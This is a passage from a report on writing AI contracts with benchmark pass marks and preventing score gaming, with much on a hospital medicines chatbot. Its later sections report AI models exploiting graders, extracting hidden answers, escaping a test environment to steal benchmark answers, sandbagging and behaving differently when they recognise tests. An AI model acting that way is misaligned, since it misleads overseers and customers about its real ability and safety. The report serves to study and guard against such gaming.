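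The GSA clause gives agencies time to test an update but no firm right to refuse it. According to Zava, a contractor that replaces a model must use reasonable efforts to provide the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to tell the agency about the retirement within five business days and do its best to provide access to the successor.

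A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model's answers less truthful or weakens its safeguards. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after users have felt the effects.

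Retesting after every minor change would be expensive, and security patches can't always wait for two pharmacists to review 1,000 new answers. A contract might let the supplier make urgent repairs immediately if a shorter test follows within days and the full test within a month. It would need to define "urgent" narrowly, or the supplier could call any update urgent.

### Faulty questions

A supplier has reason to challenge a faulty question only if its system failed it. If the expert reviewed only the challenged questions, almost every correction would raise the score, even if the test's faults had helped and hurt the system equally. The sample clause therefore also has the expert check a random sample of unchallenged questions. The expert should judge each question and its scoring rule before seeing how the system answered.

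Some professional testers already have a procedure for disputes. For example, SecureIQLab's (2026) plan for testing AI security products includes a vendor review and a dispute process. If the test is secret, each dispute reveals a question to the supplier, who must see it to challenge it. The contract could limit the number of challenges or charge the supplier for those that fail.

Removing a few bad questions is not enough if the whole test is unsound. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks based on real changes to software projects, had this problem. To pass a task, a model must write code that adds a feature and passes hidden checks without breaking the rest of the program. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding design faults and contamination in an older set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' success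 rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

OpenAI's 2026 audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of those tasks, AI agents examined each task several times, running its checks and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. The researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of all tasks in the test, and the engineers classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

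Most of the faults could make a good answer fail. Some hidden checks required details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other checks covered too little of the requested feature, so a model could pass with an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this limited coverage the most common fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, but the figure in the agents' review was only 4.1 percent.

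Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so adding or subtracting 30 points can't correct a score. A model that scores 80.3 percent has passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The checks may have been weak, the model's code may have happened to meet an unstated requirement, or the model may have reproduced the original code from its training data.

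### Replacing the battery

A contract might require a coding assistant to score 75 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. After the audit, a supplier that had scored 72 percent could blame broken tasks, and a customer could question whether a supplier that had scored 78 percent deserved to pass. If the contract had no procedure for replacing the test, the two sides would have to renegotiate when each already knew which outcome it wanted.

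The sample clause avoids this by fixing the grounds for replacement in advance and leaving the decision to an independent expert. The limit of 5 percent is a judgement call, but a pass mark of 91.9 percent leaves little room for faulty questions. A supplier should not be able to retire a battery on its own, because it would be tempted to do so after a bad result. OpenAI develops models that compete on coding tests, so its withdrawal of a recommendation is useful evidence for an expert but should not by itself decide whether a contract's test is replaced.

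The expert also needs a method for setting the new pass mark, because 91.9 percent on an easier set of questions would be a lower standard. The expert could run several systems on both sets and compare their scores. If systems that score about 92 percent on the old set average 88 percent on the new one, the new mark should be around 88. But this method carries over any faults in the old questions, so it is unreliable if the old set has been discredited. In that case, the expert would do better to have pharmacists decide directly what standard patients need.

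A rapid rise in scores is a reason to audit the test, but not always to replace it. The leading models would have fallen far short of a 50 percent pass mark on SWE-Bench Pro at the start of those eight months and met it comfortably by the end. A buyer trying to choose the best supplier would then need a harder test. But the hospital has a fixed requirement, and if every chatbot on the market passes, they may all simply be good enough.

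Two companies can replace the test battery in their contract within a week, but a statute that names a battery and version stays in force until the legislature changes it. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by letting the Commission set benchmarks through secondary legislation. A legislature that prefers to name a test can give a public body similar power to replace it, with a deadline for doing so and a rule that applies in the meantime.

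### Promises not to train on the test

The supplier's promise about training is a warranty, a contractual statement that gives the other party a remedy if it proves false. It covers close copies of test questions because, as Singh found, rewording a question removes little of the advantage gained by training on it. It also covers choosing which version to sell by its test score, because a supplier can tune its product to the test this way without training on any of the questions.

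The contract should define a close copy as a question made from a test question by translating it, rewording it or changing names and numbers, so that the same reasoning still gives the answer. A broader definition could rule out material the hospital wants the supplier to train its system on, because some material about drug interactions and safe doses will inevitably resemble the test.

If the test questions are public, the supplier can't honestly promise that none of them were in the billions of web pages used for pretraining. It can promise to filter out files with canary strings, search for exact and near matches, and disclose any it finds. A stricter promise is reasonable if the questions were secret before the first test, because the supplier could then have got them only through a leak or from its own records of earlier tests.

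Federal contracts already contain a partial version of the stricter promise. Vought requires these contracts to ban vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Secret test questions that an agency enters into a system should count as non-public inputs. But the ban doesn't expressly cover a model built for that agency alone, and it doesn't stop a vendor from using the scores to choose between versions. A procurement document from the ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, addresses the problem more directly. Its measures include checking for "overfitting to known test data" and ensuring that vendors do not train directly on that data.

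Many suppliers build their product on another company's model and know little about how it was trained. Such a supplier can vouch only for its own fine-tuning unless the developer gives it a matching promise. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes an attachment to the guidance, which says that contractors closer to the original developer in the supply chain usually have access to more information. A buyer that cannot get a promise about the underlying model should rely more on new test questions.

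A warranty is of little use if the customer cannot discover a breach, so the supplier should keep copies of its fine-tuning data, a list of its other data sources, the versions it considered and a log of every test it ran on them. Suppliers will resist giving customers this material because it includes trade secrets and sometimes personal information. Independent experts can instead search it on the supplier's premises and report only whether they found any test questions. Because a dishonest supplier might otherwise do better to delete the evidence than to keep it, the contract can also provide that an arbitrator will presume a breach if the supplier has lost or destroyed the records.

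### What happens after a failure

A hospital that has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot may need the service to continue while the supplier repairs it, so ending the contract is not always the best option. The sample clause lets the hospital suspend the system or go back to the last version that passed. The GSA clause, as quoted by Will, gives the US government a broader right to suspend use of a model "at any time", whatever its score.

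A single pass mark also makes a one-point difference decisive. A system with 918 safe answers fails and one with 919 passes, although patients would not notice the difference. A supplier just below the mark has a strong reason to find one more point by any means. The parties could reduce this effect with a price that rises gradually with the score, but the supplier would then be paid more for every extra point, including those it got by tuning. Vought warns agencies that offer performance incentives to consider carefully whether their metrics are correctly tied to the results they want.

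The sample clause requires repayment for a broken promise about training, even if the system would have passed without seeing the questions. The hospital would rarely recover anything if it had to prove that the system would otherwise have failed, because the advantage from seeing the questions varies so much between models.

Repayment alone may not deter cheating. Suppose a pass is worth $1 million in profit to a supplier, and the hospital has a one-in-five chance of discovering that it cheated. If the supplier has to give back only the $1 million, it still gains $800,000 on average. The repayment would have to exceed $5 million for cheating to lose money on average, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. Better records and inspections are a safer deterrent because they raise the chance of discovery. If that chance were one in two, a repayment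 of just over $2 million would be enough.

Suppliers will also try to limit what they owe. According to Will, GSA agreed that if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the affected order. A hospital that accepted a cap of that size on all of a supplier's liability would weaken its warranty considerably.

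### Contracts and guarantees in use

It is very hard to find a public example of a contract that combines a fixed set of tests, a numerical pass mark and a warranty that the model was not trained on the questions. Some may exist, since companies usually keep their contracts confidential. The published US government terms include some of these elements but no numerical pass mark. Vought's memorandum gives agencies secret test data and continued access for testing, and encourages each agency to set its own performance standards. The GSA clause lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing, and neither Will nor Zava reports a minimum score.

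According to Harper, the Pentagon uses its templates to ask vendors mainly for documents that show compliance with the Trump administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. This flexibility suits an agency that buys many different systems, but two vendors could submit quite different evidence for the same claim.

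The final GSA clause takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Precedence matters for testing because a vendor's standard terms might otherwise restrict what a customer may test or disclose. Vought separately requires contracts to let agencies share a vendor's test results within the government.

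The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a policy from the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic and the German reinsurer Munich Re. It covers up to €15 million in losses if an AI system misses an accuracy target that its supplier has guaranteed to a customer. The policy states the target, which varies by system. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gave as examples a valuation model that comes within 10 percent of a property's sale price and a fraud detector that catches at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions.

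Munich Re has sold cover of this kind since 2018, starting with a fraud detection model. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the insurer first examines how the company builds and updates its model, then uses past performance records to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. One customer, TWAICE, guarantees its estimates of the condition of electric-car batteries, and Carrier Management (2022) reports that Munich Re backs the guarantee.

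Mosaic monitors performance by comparing a model's predictions with what later happened, so these guarantees depend on real events instead of a fixed set of questions. A supplier can't train its model on next year's house sales, but it could still meet a badly drafted target with a useless model. A fraud detector that flagged every transaction would meet a target of catching 98 percent of fraud, so the guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms, much as the Chinese standard limits refusals of harmless questions.

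This method works where errors eventually become known, as they do when a house sells. A patient who follows bad advice about a medicine may recover without knowing the advice was wrong, or become ill without connecting the two. For a system that gives such advice, a prepared test with expert graders may be the only practical way to count errors. An insured guarantee also has a limited scope. Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* reports that Munich Re's guarantees hold only for the uses specified in advance. If nurses began to use the patients' chatbot to calculate doses for intensive care, neither such a guarantee nor the hospital's test result would cover that use.

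## Ways to reach the required score without meeting its purpose

The sample contract restricts training, retakes and changes of version because a supplier could use any of them to get the required score without providing the safety the hospital is paying for. There are other ways to do this too. Developers use some of the ways below deliberately, while others can arise unintentionally.

| Route | Who causes it | Effect at a pass floor | Effect at a capability ceiling |
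|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions or close copies | The developer, on purpose or by accident | Raises the score | Usually unwelcome to the developer, because it raises the score |
| Testing many versions and reporting one | The developer | The luckiest high score passes | The luckiest low score avoids the extra duties |
| Exploiting the grader or test software | Usually the model | Raises the score | Makes the model's real ability hard to establish |
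| Treating the auditor's questions differently | The developer | The auditor sees better answers than users get | The auditor sees weaker answers than the model can give |
| Scoring low on purpose | The developer or the model | No benefit | Hides ability |
| Recognising a test | The model | Can make it look safer than it is in use | Can hide dangerous behaviour |

### Training on the questions

A developer that has the questions, or can guess them closely, can train its model on good answers to them. China's official safety test has created a market for help with passing it. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report from that December, according to which specialised agencies help AI companies pass, much as tutors prepare pupils for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. (The headline confuses the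 main bank of 2,000 questions with the smaller bank of questions to refuse.)

For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student start-up and contacted vendors on the shopping site Taobao, who quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the registration of a generative AI service. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, with a refund if the authorities rejected them, but left the customer to optimise the model. Larger firms such as RealAI also attack models to find their weaknesses and sell filters for the models' answers.

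Coaching isn't necessarily cheating, and neither account mentions an agency that trains models on the questions officials will ask. ChinaTalk, citing the Journal, reports that companies test their models on databases of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. A model that learned to handle that many varied questions would probably be safer with real users too. Training on the 1,000 questions in the next assessment would raise the score but benefit users much less.

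A model can also pass such a test while remaining weak in areas the test doesn't cover. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that researchers outside China consider Chinese chatbots safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Woo that Chinese chatbots are easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information when users write in English. The Chinese standard requires test questions only in the languages a service offers, so a provider whose service is only in Chinese could pass without fixing this weakness.

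Training material that merely resembles the test can produce a large but narrow gain. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar test questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Their performance on other tasks improved little.

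Contamination in its new model doesn't help a developer that wants to stay under a capability ceiling, but under the EU's exemption for similarly safe models, the developer would benefit if the reference model were contaminated.

### Testing many versions and reporting one

Suppose a supplier builds ten versions of the medicines chatbot, each of which answers 89 percent of patients' questions safely, and tests each version on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions. The scores will scatter around 89 percent with a standard error of about one point, and the highest of the ten will average about 90.5 percent. If the pass mark is 90 percent, there is about an 84 percent chance that at least one version will pass.

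Choosing the best version is normal product development, and if the versions really differ, the winner is probably better than the rest. But its score overstates how much better. If the versions' true rates vary with a standard deviation of *τ* and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of *σ*, then (for bell-shaped distributions) about *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of the winner's lead over the average is real. When *τ* and *σ* are both one percentage point, about half of the lead is luck. To remove this bias, the supplier may choose a version by any method, but the score that counts should come from retesting that version on new questions.

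Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

The researchers then tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. A 17-point lead on this scale means winning only about 52 percent of votes, and here it was due entirely to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had its own models on the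 site, but the result with identical copies doesn't depend on the researchers being impartial.

Llama 4 also shows a cruder form of selection, in which the developer enters one model and releases another. When Llama 4 launched in April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025), but the version people could download was different. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that the released comparisons show long, heavily formatted answers. After LMArena added the downloadable version, a social media user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

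Like the Texarkana contractors, Meta could argue from the wording of the rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

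A contract therefore needs to require the supplier to deliver the same version that was tested, as the sample clause does with Schedule A. If the contract sets several thresholds, it should also require a single version to meet them all. Otherwise a supplier could pass the safety test with a cautious version and the helpfulness test with a more talkative one.

When a rule sets a maximum capability score, a developer can run the test several times and report only the lowest result. Suppose the maximum is 60 percent on a set of virology problems, and a model can solve 62 percent of such problems. If its developer ran five tests of 200 problems each, the lowest score would average about 58 percent, and at least one score would be at or below the maximum more than 80 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three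 private versions at once. A contract or statute could similarly require a complete log of tests, including those the developer abandoned.

### Exploiting the grader or test software

In tests with automatic checks, such as SWE-Bench Pro, a capable model may pass the checks without doing the job, even if its developer doesn't intend this. Training rewards a model for passing automatic checks, and a model that learns to pass them by any available means may do the same in an audit.

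METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results, it estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it half the time.

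METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more of it in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate work that exposed information about the hidden checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how the evaluator counts such runs:

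| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If a statute had required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have been below the threshold by METR's usual method and far above it by the other two. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

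How a tester scores a run in which the model cheated should depend on the kind of threshold. For a pass floor, it is sensible to count the run as a failure, because the customer wants a system that does the job by permitted means. For a capability ceiling, this can be dangerous, because the model might also have been able to complete the task honestly, and a failure would then understate its ability. The tester should close the loophole and run the task again, or at least report the score under each scoring rule.

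How often models cheat varies widely between tests. *The Score on the Box*, an article by LayerLens, a company that sells evaluation software, cites rates measured by NIST, the US standards agency. Models gamed the grader in 4.8 percent of cases on CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, but in 0.2 percent on SWE-bench. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects the rate, so testers should state plainly what is forbidden.

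A model can also go outside the test to find the answers. According to *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to steal benchmark answers. Keeping questions out of the training data would not prevent this.

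### Treating the auditor's questions differently

A company that knows which requests come from an auditor can give the auditor better answers than it gives customers. Volkswagen did something similar with cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of programming nearly half a million diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

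The makers of an AI service are in a stronger position than Volkswagen was, because they usually run the model on their own computers and receive every question. They also need to change very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the number for an audit of fairness, in which a regulator compares how often a system approves people from two groups. If the true difference between the approval rates is *d*, the regulator allows *ε*, and the smaller group has *n* people in the audit, the company must change at least

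(*d* − *ε*) × *n*

answers, rounded up. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by at most 1/*n*. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, two altered answers are enough to hide an excess of one percentage point. For the medicines chatbot, a supplier whose system gave 890 safe answers out of 1,000 would have to improve 29 of the others to reach 919.

Meta used a related method on Japanese regulators, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained for an investigation republished by Carrier Management. In 2024 the regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to see how many scams they could find. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, which it expected to cost about $2 billion worldwide and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue.

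Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators.

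Meta's spokesman denied that this was misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, went back to polluting as soon as the test ended. But the regulators were using their searches as a sample, and a sample is a poor guide to the whole once a company has cleaned up that sample in particular. Godinot and colleagues therefore treat the episode as manipulation of an audit.

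A company can also stay under a capability ceiling by giving the auditor a weaker model, or one with heavier filters, than its customers get. Auditors can guard against this by hiding which questions are theirs, since the company would then have to improve or weaken its answers to everyone to change its score.

### Scoring low on purpose

A developer can lower a model's score without altering the model by using poor instructions, withholding tools or allowing too little computing time, and then accurately report what happened. A developer can also train the model to hide an ability. Researchers study this with "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular phrase.

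A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show why. In a survival bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and the process stops if its total reward falls below a cut-off. In the paper's version, which is modified to resemble a safety evaluation, a perfectly rational agent does best by sandbagging. So a capability ceiling can itself give a model with its own goals a reason to score low.

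There is some evidence that real models do this. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to. More often, researchers have instructed or trained models to sandbag, which shows that models can do it but not how often they would do it unprompted.

Proving that a model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, is difficult because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model hid the right one or didn't know it. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model a harmless test but told it that the result would stand in for a test of dangerous capabilities and that a high score would lead to its modification. The paper counted a wrong answer as sandbagged only if the same model had answered that question correctly under ordinary conditions and a second model, after reading the first model's reasoning,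 judged the mistake deliberate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team built models that underperformed and another tried to detect them. A password-locked model counted as sandbagging only if, on 100 samples of some task, it scored at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it. This excluded models that had really lost the ability. The difference also had to be statistically significant by McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two conditions give different results. Suppose a model gets 12 questions right only with the password and two right only without it. If the password made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time.

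An auditor doesn't normally know the password, but could instead use a method from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25 out of 100 four-choice questions right by guessing, so someone who gets only ten right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

The below-chance check works poorly on language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines the same habit in Llama-3-8B by shuffling the options to see whether the model's choices follow the letter or the content. A strong preference for one letter is a warning sign, but a more sophisticated model could imitate an ordinary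 pattern of mistakes. The check would also miss a developer that only has to lower a score from 70 percent to just under a 60 percent ceiling, because a score of 58 percent is still far above chance.

Another way to detect sandbagging requires access to the model's weights. Tice and colleagues (2024) found that adding a little random noise to the weights can raise a sandbagging model's scores. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted whatever was holding the score down.

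### Recognising a test without anyone intending it

A language model can learn to recognise tests from ordinary training, because test questions often have an artificial style and training data includes a lot of writing about AI testing. It doesn't need software written for that purpose, as Volkswagen did to detect emissions tests. The model may then behave differently when tested, even if nobody at the developer planned it.

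*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from several laboratories. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that its models recognised a test in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Models often recognise a test without saying so. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in only about 9 percent of transcripts, so an auditor who searches for such remarks will miss many cases.

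Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test, though recognition alone does not prove this. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied training that discourages models from acting covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of being tested. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about tests, covert behaviour became more common, so part of the apparent improvement seems to have come from the models noticing the test.

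Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in ordinary use:

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

In one example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, below the limit of 10 percent. If it schemes in 25 percent of cases in use, the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 points, and the test hides a failure. When the threshold is a minimum, a positive differential can hide a failure. A medicines chatbot that gives safe answers 92 percent of the time in the test and 88 percent with patients has a differential of +4 points. If the minimum lies between those two rates, the chatbot passes the test but should fail.

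Asking more questions of the same kind reduces the margin of error but does not reveal whether a model behaves safely only when tested. Averaging results across test-like and ordinary conditions does not reveal it either. A model that behaves safely in every test and never in use can have the same 50% average as one that behaves safely half the time in both. An auditor has to run the same tasks in both settings and report the results separately. This is hard to do well, because the "ordinary" version has to look ordinary to the model, and some tasks have no natural equivalent outside a test.

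Test recognition also makes it hard to compare versions of a model. Suppose a new version attacks outside systems less often than the old one in a cybersecurity test, but its output more often mentions that it is being tested. The new version may be better behaved, better at recognizing the test, or both.

A model that recognizes a test can also inflate its capability score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified BrowseComp, a public test of web research, while taking it. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that the model suspected a benchmark because the questions were extremely specific and combined many conditions. It guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Searching the training data for BrowseComp questions would not have revealed the problem, because the model obtained the answers during the test.

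### Cheating, accidents and real improvement

A rise in a score does not show which of these things happened. Suppose the medicines chatbot improves from 85 to 94 percent on a question bank after an update. If it also scores about 93 percent on new questions of the same kind, the supplier has made it safer, even if it studied earlier failures closely. If it scores 86 percent on the new questions, nearly all of the improvement is limited to the bank and the score is inflated. An investigator would then need the supplier's training records, test logs and messages to find out whether it trained on the questions deliberately or picked them up from the web by mistake.

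When a rule sets a maximum score for a capability, the equivalent distinction is between removing an ability and hiding it. Filtering dangerous virology out of the training data may produce a lower score that reflects a real loss of ability. But if a password or a small amount of further training restores the full ability, the low score was misleading, whatever the developer intended.

A clause should attach different consequences to each case:

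- A supplier that has improved its product keeps its pass. If every gain after targeted training counted as gaming, suppliers would have a reason to leave known weaknesses alone.
- After accidental contamination, the affected score no longer counts and the system takes a new test. The supplier must disclose what it found but pays no penalty beyond the cost of retesting.
- After deliberate gaming, the customer can end the contract and recover its money. If the only consequence were another test, cheating would cost a supplier almost nothing.

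If a model exploits the grader without being instructed to, the customer should treat the first occurrence as an accident. The supplier should pay for the new test and correct the behaviour, because the same behaviour could harm users. If the supplier knew about it and did not disclose it, the customer should be able to treat the result as deliberate gaming.

The sample contract makes the supplier repay its fees if anyone has trained the system on the bank's questions, even by accident, so a supplier that discovered a leaked question in its data would have a reason not to report it. A better version would require only a new test if the supplier had been unaware of the exposure and reported it within, say, ten working days of finding it.

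## Whether to publish the test questions or keep them secret

Many test owners publish their questions, and a leak matters only when the owner was keeping them secret. Publishing the questions lets anyone check them and repeat the test, but it also lets developers train on them. Keeping them secret makes such training harder, but everyone else then has to trust the test owner.

A test owner can publish either the content of a test or its design and withhold the other. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues define the content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching a model's answer to the key, and the method of combining the results into one score. They define the design as the quality the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

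| Option | Example | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | HELM, a Stanford University benchmark with public questions, answers and scoring programs | Anyone can check or repeat the test | Developers can train on the questions |
| Keep the questions secret and publish the design | The SAT university entrance exam | Outsiders can judge what the score means | They cannot check individual questions |
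| Keep nearly everything secret | SEAL, a set of model rankings by the data company Scale AI, which discloses mainly broad subject areas | Developers have little to study | Outsiders have to trust the test owner |
| Publish a practice set and keep the official set secret | Contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants get feedback as they work but hidden data decide the final ranking | Developers know what to prepare for | They can tune a model to the style of the practice set |

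### When secrecy makes people prepare more

Keeping test questions secret can lead people to prepare broadly or not to prepare at all. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares pupils facing an exam with drivers who might be caught speeding. If the police announce which stretches of road they are watching, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the expected fine outweighs the time saved by speeding, and otherwise don't slow down at all.

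Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, an exam covers two of them, and a pupil loses 10 points for each tested topic they haven't learned. If the school keeps the two topics secret, each of the ten has a two-in-ten chance of being tested, so a pupil who skips one loses an average of 2 points (10 × 2/10). A pupil who would give up at most 1 point to avoid learning a topic will learn all ten, while one who would give up as many as 3 will learn none. If the school announces the two topics, both pupils will learn those two and ignore the other eight.

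Keeping the questions secret therefore works better for the first pupil, and publishing them works better for the second. Lazear concludes that the best rules depend on how difficult learning and monitoring are, and that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult.

By the same reasoning, if the hospital keeps its questions secret, a large AI developer that can cheaply improve its model's answers on one more group of drugs will cover every group. A small supplier that has to pay pharmacists to prepare the training material might decide the work isn't worth it and hope for easy questions. The hospital would get more from that supplier by naming the few drugs that matter most.

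The hospital can also change the incentives. If the exam covered four topics instead of two, or if the penalty were 20 points instead of 10, a pupil who skipped a topic would lose 4 points on average, and both pupils would learn all ten. Examining pupils on a whole syllabus takes a lot of time, but a chatbot can answer 1,000 questions quickly. Grading the answers is still expensive. A random sample of that size would include most of the common drugs, so a supplier could not expect to ignore many of them without being penalised.

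The comparison with pupils partly fails because Lazear's pupils learn the topics that the school announces, while a developer that has the exact questions can easily train its model to reproduce the answers instead. A test owner that wants the benefits of an announcement should therefore publish the topics and keep the questions secret.

With a single pass mark, the supplier also faces no separate penalty for each topic, so it could neglect one topic completely and still pass, as under the Chinese standard.

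Under a capability ceiling, a developer that knew the virology questions could train the model to forget or withhold only the facts needed to answer them, leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact. Some questions about pathogens could also help people who want to misuse the pathogens, which is a separate reason for secrecy.

### Uncertain weights and random decisions

In Lazear's model, pupils find every topic equally hard. A developer usually finds some improvements easier than others, and knows better than its customer which ones they are. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes a similar problem, in which an employer gives a worker two tasks and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, the worker puts too much effort into the easier one. The employer can instead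 announce two possible pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the work is done.

Suppose a supplier can afford to raise its chatbot's helpfulness score by 12 points or its safety score by 10, or to split the money and raise them by 6 and 5. If the customer weights the two scores equally, spending everything on helpfulness adds 6 points to the combined score, while an even split adds 5.5. If the customer will instead toss a coin to decide which score gets 80 percent of the weight, spending everything on helpfulness adds either 9.6 or 2.4 points, while an even split adds either 5.8 or 5.2. A cautious supplier will then split the money, accepting an average gain of 5.5 points instead of 6 to avoid the risk of gaining only 2.4.

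A supplier that cares only about the average will still put all its effort into helpfulness. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better when the worker isn't cautious enough to divide the effort or has no private knowledge about which task is easier, or when the employer has too little need for balance between the tasks. A start-up whose survival depends on one contract may be cautious enough, but a company with thousands of customers may not be. A cautious supplier will also charge more to accept the risk that comes with uncertainty.

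Ederer and colleagues trace the underlying idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not predict which part their examiners would choose.

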